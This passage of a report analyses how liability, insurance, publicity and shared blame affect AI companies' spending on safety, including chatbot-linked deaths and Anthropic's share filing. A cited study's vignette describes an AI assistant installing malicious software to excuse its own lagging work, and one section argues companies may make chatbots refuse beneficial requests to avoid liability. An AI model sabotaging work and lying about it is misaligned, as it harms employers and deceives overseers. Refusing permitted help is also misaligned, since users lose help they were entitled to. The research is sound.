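Suppose a developer can spend $4 million on a safeguard that would prevent $10 million of expected harm, such as a 10% chance of a $100 million loss. A developer that would have to pay for all the harm will buy the safeguard. If courts would make it pay only 30%, the safeguard saves it $3 million in expected damages and costs $4 million, so the developer is $1 million better off without it.

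Joint and several liability can change the company's decision. If users bear the other 70% of the fault but have no money, the company expects to pay the full $10 million, so it buys the safeguard. If users can pay, the company can usually recover their share from them, and its expected cost returns to $3 million. If users can't pay their share in a fraction *p* of cases, the company expects to pay 3 + 7*p* million dollars, which exceeds the cost of the safeguard once *p* is above one-seventh, or about 14%.

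In every row of the table, the safeguard costs $4 million and would prevent $10 million of expected harm, and the victims are not at fault.

| Situation | What the company expects to pay without the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm | $10 million | Buy |
| It pays for 30% | $3 million | Don't buy |
| It is 30% at fault, with joint and several liability and users who can't pay | $10 million | Buy |
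| It is fully at fault, but only a third of victims sue | $3.3 million | Don't buy |
| It has $2 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm | $2 million | Don't buy |

These sums assume that the company pays whether or not it was careful. Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care normally owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, which gives it an extra reason to buy safeguards. Suppose a $4 million safeguard cuts expected harm from $15 million to $5 million and the company's share is 30%. Buying it would therefore cost the company $4 million, compared with the $4.5 million it would otherwise expect to pay in damages. The joint liability that Nguyen and colleagues propose would preserve this incentive, because it applies only to careless parties. But the incentive is weaker for AI than for most products, because nobody can be sure which safeguards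 a court will consider reasonable.

Users need a reason to take care too. If they could prevent the same $10 million of harm by spending $1 million worth of time checking the AI system's work, that would be better than a $4 million safeguard. But they would have no financial reason to check if the company always paid for all the harm. Joint and several liability keeps this incentive for users who can pay, since the company can pursue them for their share, but users with no money have little to lose under any rule. The reasoning also assumes that people weigh costs and benefits, which is more plausible for a bank using an AI agent than for a suicidal teenager.

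Many victims never sue, which lowers the company's expected cost just as a smaller share of the fault would. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), about AI systems that give legal help, points out that proving a case often costs too much and that providers use contracts to limit what they owe. Such contracts mainly affect customers, since other victims, such as a stranger whose bank account an AI agent has emptied, never agreed to any terms.

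Making the developer pay more can also affect the businesses that build products on its models. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), extra liability gives the developer more reason to want safe products, but it also reduces everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the costs. The developer may also pass its liability on by charging those businesses more for access.

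### Harms too large to pay for

The last row of the table illustrates an argument by the economist Steven Shavell, which *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* applies to AI start-ups. A company that can't pay for all the damage it might cause will ignore any liability beyond its assets. The expected harm in that row is still $10 million, but the company can lose only the $2 billion it has. Joint and several liability doesn't help if no other defendant has the money either.

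Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, but that many start-ups could not. That sum is roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company. His figures for Anthropic are already out of date. He put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it now has $131 billion on hand.

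Even with $131 billion to lose, Anthropic could not cover the worst harms it describes. If it had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would again be $10 million, but Anthropic would expect to pay only about $1.3 million. A $4 million safeguard would not be worth buying on financial grounds alone.

Trout nevertheless doubts that limited assets are the main problem, which surprised him because he had previously argued that they were. Shavell considers only the money a company has now, not its future profits or its leaders' other aims. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, though this is an intuition, not evidence. He thinks the race for market share matters more, because a start-up that falls behind may lose its investors long before a rare catastrophe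 happens.

### What companies changed after deaths

Chai, Character.AI and OpenAI all changed their products after the deaths described earlier. Each company was under more than one kind of pressure.

| Change | Timing | Company's explanation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai adds help text beneath unsafe topics | 2023, after reports of the Belgian man's death | It was working to make its model safer | Press coverage |
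| Character.AI adds disclaimers, better detection of harmful content and a more restricted model for minors | October 2024, as Megan Garcia's lawsuit became public | Protecting users under 18 | Press coverage |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Announced October 2025, in force that November | Questions from regulators | New state laws, a proposed federal ban, more lawsuits |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | Announced and launched September 2025, after the Raine family sued in August | Helping parents limit and monitor children's use | A federal inquiry and a Senate hearing that month |
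| OpenAI changes its rules on alerting police | 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting | The attacker's account had not met the old threshold | Canadian ministers threatened to impose changes |

The timing suggests that companies respond more to publicity than to deaths. Sewell Setzer died eight months before Character.AI announced its first changes, and Adam Raine died almost five months before OpenAI announced parental controls. The companies may not have known about the deaths until the families came forward. If so, they may have acted partly because they learned of the deaths from the lawsuits, apart from any threat of damages.

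Blame can also change a company's behaviour without a lawsuit from a victim's family. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta policy that appeared to let chatbots have romantic conversations with minors. Meta then said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or inappropriate romantic topics with teenagers, and described the changes as interim.

Character.AI's reason for ending open-ended chats for minors is particularly unclear. The decision came a year after Garcia sued, but one day after two senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September. New York's law on AI companions was about to take effect, and California had just passed SB 243. Neither state law required companies to stop such chats, so compliance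 can't fully explain the decision. Character.AI may have wanted to discourage stricter laws, limit future lawsuits or protect children, but the available evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

There is little evidence that the changes worked. After Chai added the help text, a Vice journalist tested its chatbot and found that it would still describe suicide methods when she asked. The test was informal, but it showed a serious failure in the situation the text was meant to address.

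Character.AI's ban should prevent harmful open-ended chats on its app with users the company identifies as minors, but it can't protect minors who pass as adults or move to another chatbot. No public study appears to have measured how often either happens.

OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The company also admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which parental controls don't fix. In January 2026 it began introducing a system that estimates users' ages and automatically protects those it classifies as minors. Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old from Lebanon, died that April. His death means that the existence of these measures isn't enough to show that the problem is solved, though it doesn't prove that they failed, because the new system may not have reached his account and nobody can count any deaths that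 the controls prevented.

The new rules on alerting police are even harder to assess, because a warning that prevents violence may leave nothing to report. Mistaken warnings send police to the homes of people who were writing fiction or venting. In August 2026, prosecutors in Massachusetts charged a teenager with murdering his mother and brother, and officials said he had asked ChatGPT for fantasy stories about killing his family. To assess the rules fairly, researchers would need to know how many harmless users make similar requests, as well as how many dangerous users OpenAI reports.

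None of this measures investment. Adding help text costs very little, while a company that excludes minors loses customers. To learn whether blame increases spending on safety, researchers would need budgets from before and after a lawsuit, ideally alongside those of similar companies that weren't sued.

### How large are the claims?

A filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 made public Anthropic's plans to sell shares. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe business risks. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence and failure to warn among them. Anthropic says it is still unclear whether courts will treat AI systems as products or services. It also disclosed that the FTC had that month demanded information about consumer protection and product safety.

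Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic warned it could face large claims if its AI agents cause harm while acting for users, and was unsure how far its contracts would protect it. The bank theft in Carro and Lagnado's experiments would be an example of such harm.

Companies selling shares have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out. The list therefore shows that Anthropic's lawyers take such claims seriously, but not that the claims affect how its engineers work. Mowshowitz considers much of the filing boilerplate. He thinks Anthropic is understating both the dangers of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to seem like a normal company.

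The size of the claims relative to revenue is more informative. Anthropic's largest known payment is a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is unrelated to physical safety.

| Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|
| $1.5 billion copyright settlement | About 9% of Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| The same settlement | About four-fifths of its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter |
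| $243 million, the size of the Autopilot verdict against Tesla | Less than a day and a half of its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion |

A single verdict like Tesla's would therefore do little financial damage to Anthropic, but many at once could seriously hurt any developer. If each of the 33 cases in California's proceeding against OpenAI ended with an award of $243 million, the total would be about $8 billion. If each award were only the $43 million that Tesla owed in compensation, the total would be about $1.4 billion. According to Trout, OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, and its revenue has probably grown since. No jury has yet found OpenAI liable for a death, so these totals illustrate the scale and aren't forecasts.

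Delays may cost a developer more than lawsuits do. Almazora reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next major model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft, and warned investors that similar pauses could delay revenue and help competitors. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $5.6 billion a month. If a month's delay cost it even a tenth of that, the loss would be more than twice the verdict against Tesla. No family or customer had sued Anthropic over stolen models when it paused, so fear of lawsuits is not the only reason a developer takes costly precautions.

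### What insurers add

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to be careful. In the opening example, if the insurer pays for all the harm and charges the same premium with or without the $4 million safeguard, the company has no financial reason to buy it. If installing the safeguard lowers the premium by more than $4 million, the company buys it. Insurers can also inspect a company, make it pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover it.

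*Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurance will follow cyber insurance, where insurers moved from broad, expensive policies to ones that require and reward specific security measures. Trout is more cautious, noting that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. He thinks insurers could improve safety most for catastrophic risks, but only if governments required the largest developers to buy cover, preferably from a single specialised insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund his study.

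Insurers seem reluctant to cover AI for now. Trout cites a law firm's account of how clauses excluding AI are spreading in ordinary business policies. Insurers have reason to be wary, because in the 2010s some found that old policies covered cyberattacks they had never meant to insure. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers would not fully cover them.

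Anthropic's filing supports the same conclusion. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement and that the cost of insuring Anthropic's directors and officers is rising. Anthropic has also made some uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the company's warning that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover the largest disasters.

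A developer without insurance has to pay for its accidents, which should make it more careful to prevent the ones it can afford to pay for. But no insurer checks its safeguards.

### Which harms get attention

Character.AI's and OpenAI's best-known changes protect minors, although many of the people whose families have sued were adults. Legislators have focused on children, and a company can restrict a child's account with less objection than an adult's. Companies may also concentrate on harms that make the news, but news coverage alone doesn't explain the focus on minors, because Chung and colleagues found more articles about adults than about minors.

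Companies may also give rare catastrophes too little attention because preventing a disaster that may never happen wins few customers. Trout argues that competition already rewards companies for fixing common faults, such as chatbots that invent facts, because these annoy customers. As evidence that companies neglect rarer dangers, he points to reports that they rushed tests for dangerous abilities, and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman AI.

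Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer wanted it to have "much more" priority when the examples of such research included biased AI. Trout infers that the experts thought companies were neglecting catastrophic risks in particular. However, the survey measured opinions about priorities, not how much companies spend on safety.

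A famous case can also lead to wider improvements. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI said it was working to keep its safeguards from weakening in long conversations, a problem that also affects adults.

### Warnings and refusals

A company that wants to limit its liability may choose the cheapest precaution that looks good in court. A warning costs almost nothing compared with a $4 million safeguard, and it lets the company answer a claim that it failed to warn users. Chai's help text and some of Character.AI's first changes were precautions of this kind.

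Refusing to help is another cheap way for a company to avoid liability. Suppose answering medical questions earns a company $1 million, benefits users by $20 million and causes $3 million of harm that the company must pay for. The company would lose $2 million by answering, so it refuses, even though users would gain far more than they lost. This happens because the company pays for the harm but receives only a small part of the benefit.

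Chatbots can also refuse too little. A woman in Seattle died from a seizure in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication and planned how she should do it. Refusing to make that plan would have been sensible. Whether a refusal is excessive depends on the request, so counting refusals can't show whether a chatbot is too cautious.

Developers also have commercial reasons not to refuse too many requests, since customers can switch to a more helpful competitor. Anthropic launched a product for financial advisers in September 2026, weeks before it warned investors about lawsuits over its models' output. Fear of liability had not kept it out of a sensitive field. But according to Almazora, Anthropic stresses that investment recommendations remain subject to human review and approval, which could put advisers in the moral crumple zone.

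### Reasons not to look for danger

Evidence that a company knew about a danger can hurt it in court, as in the cases against Google and Tesla. A company might therefore decide it is safer not to investigate, or not to write down what it finds.

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies hit by a cyberattack and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and keep the findings secret to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Other companies then can't learn from the attack. The paper predicts the same will happen with AI, but its evidence comes from cybersecurity.

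Avoiding tests is risky for a developer, however. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer that tested too little about as much as one that ignored its test results. A court can also find a company negligent for failing to run tests that a careful competitor would have run. And testing may reveal a fault that the company can fix before it leads to harm and a lawsuit.

Some developers do look for damaging findings and publish them, as Anthropic did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Securities law gives a company selling shares another reason to disclose what it knows. Fear of lawsuits therefore doesn't always keep companies silent, but outsiders can't tell how often it does, because they can't count findings that were never released.

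Almazora reports that Anthropic suspended some of its pre-release cybersecurity tests in response to its incidents. This protects outsiders from accidents during testing, but it may leave Anthropic knowing less about what a model can do at release.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends disclosure laws and a government database where companies could report incidents anonymously. Mandatory disclosure would remove some of the advantage companies gain by hiding a problem they find, but it would have less effect on companies that never look for problems, unless the law also required testing. The paper warns against granting complete immunity to any company whose system meets a certified standard, because immunity would remove the pressure to exceed that standard.

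### Blame that spreads to other companies

A careful company gains less from its caution if the public blames all AI for one system's behaviour. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether a single assistant's wrongdoing affects people's views of others like it. Some participants read about an assistant that installed malicious software at work so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Others read about an assistant that installed ordinary software and harmed nobody. All then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to behave immorally.

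| Study | Group that participants rated | After neutral behaviour | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 720 people | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| First, 720 people | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Second, 684 people | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Second, 684 people | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, the wrongdoing damaged both groups' reputations, with no significant difference between them. The second study named the assistant Ezal and used much broader groups. One AI's wrongdoing still made people think worse of AIs in general, whereas one human's wrongdoing hardly affected their view of humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are.

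The double standard is in how much participants' opinions changed. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, they thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to behave immorally. People also have a lifetime of evidence about humanity, so one more bad person should hardly change their minds. Earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, found a similar pattern for ordinary mistakes. People generalised more from an AI's error in a government welfare programme than from a human's.

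If customers react in the same way, they could weaken the financial case for a safeguard. In the earlier example, the company would pay 30% of the harm. If an accident would also lead to $2 million in expected lost sales, and the company alone bore that loss, the safeguard would save it $5 million, more than the $4 million cost. If four similar companies shared the lost sales equally, the safeguard would save the company only $3.5 million, and it would not buy it. Trout describes this as free-riding, in which careless companies benefit from a reputation that careful ones pay to maintain.

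But Manoli and colleagues asked about AIs, not the companies that make them, and did not ask participants to choose a product. People may distrust AI in general and still prefer one developer to another. Trout notes that customers can compare everyday reliability through reviews and published tests, although businesses find it much harder to judge risks that appear only after they have used a system widely. *Operational Agency* observes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures, which would make little sense if customers ignored the differences between them.

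Shared blame can also give companies a reason to act together. A developer that may lose customers because of a competitor's accident benefits from rules that make the competitor more careful. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but would slow development of its most advanced models only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic may sincerely worry that acting alone would achieve nothing, or it may want to avoid falling behind competitors. Blaming Anthropic alone would probably not change its position, but a rule for all developers might.
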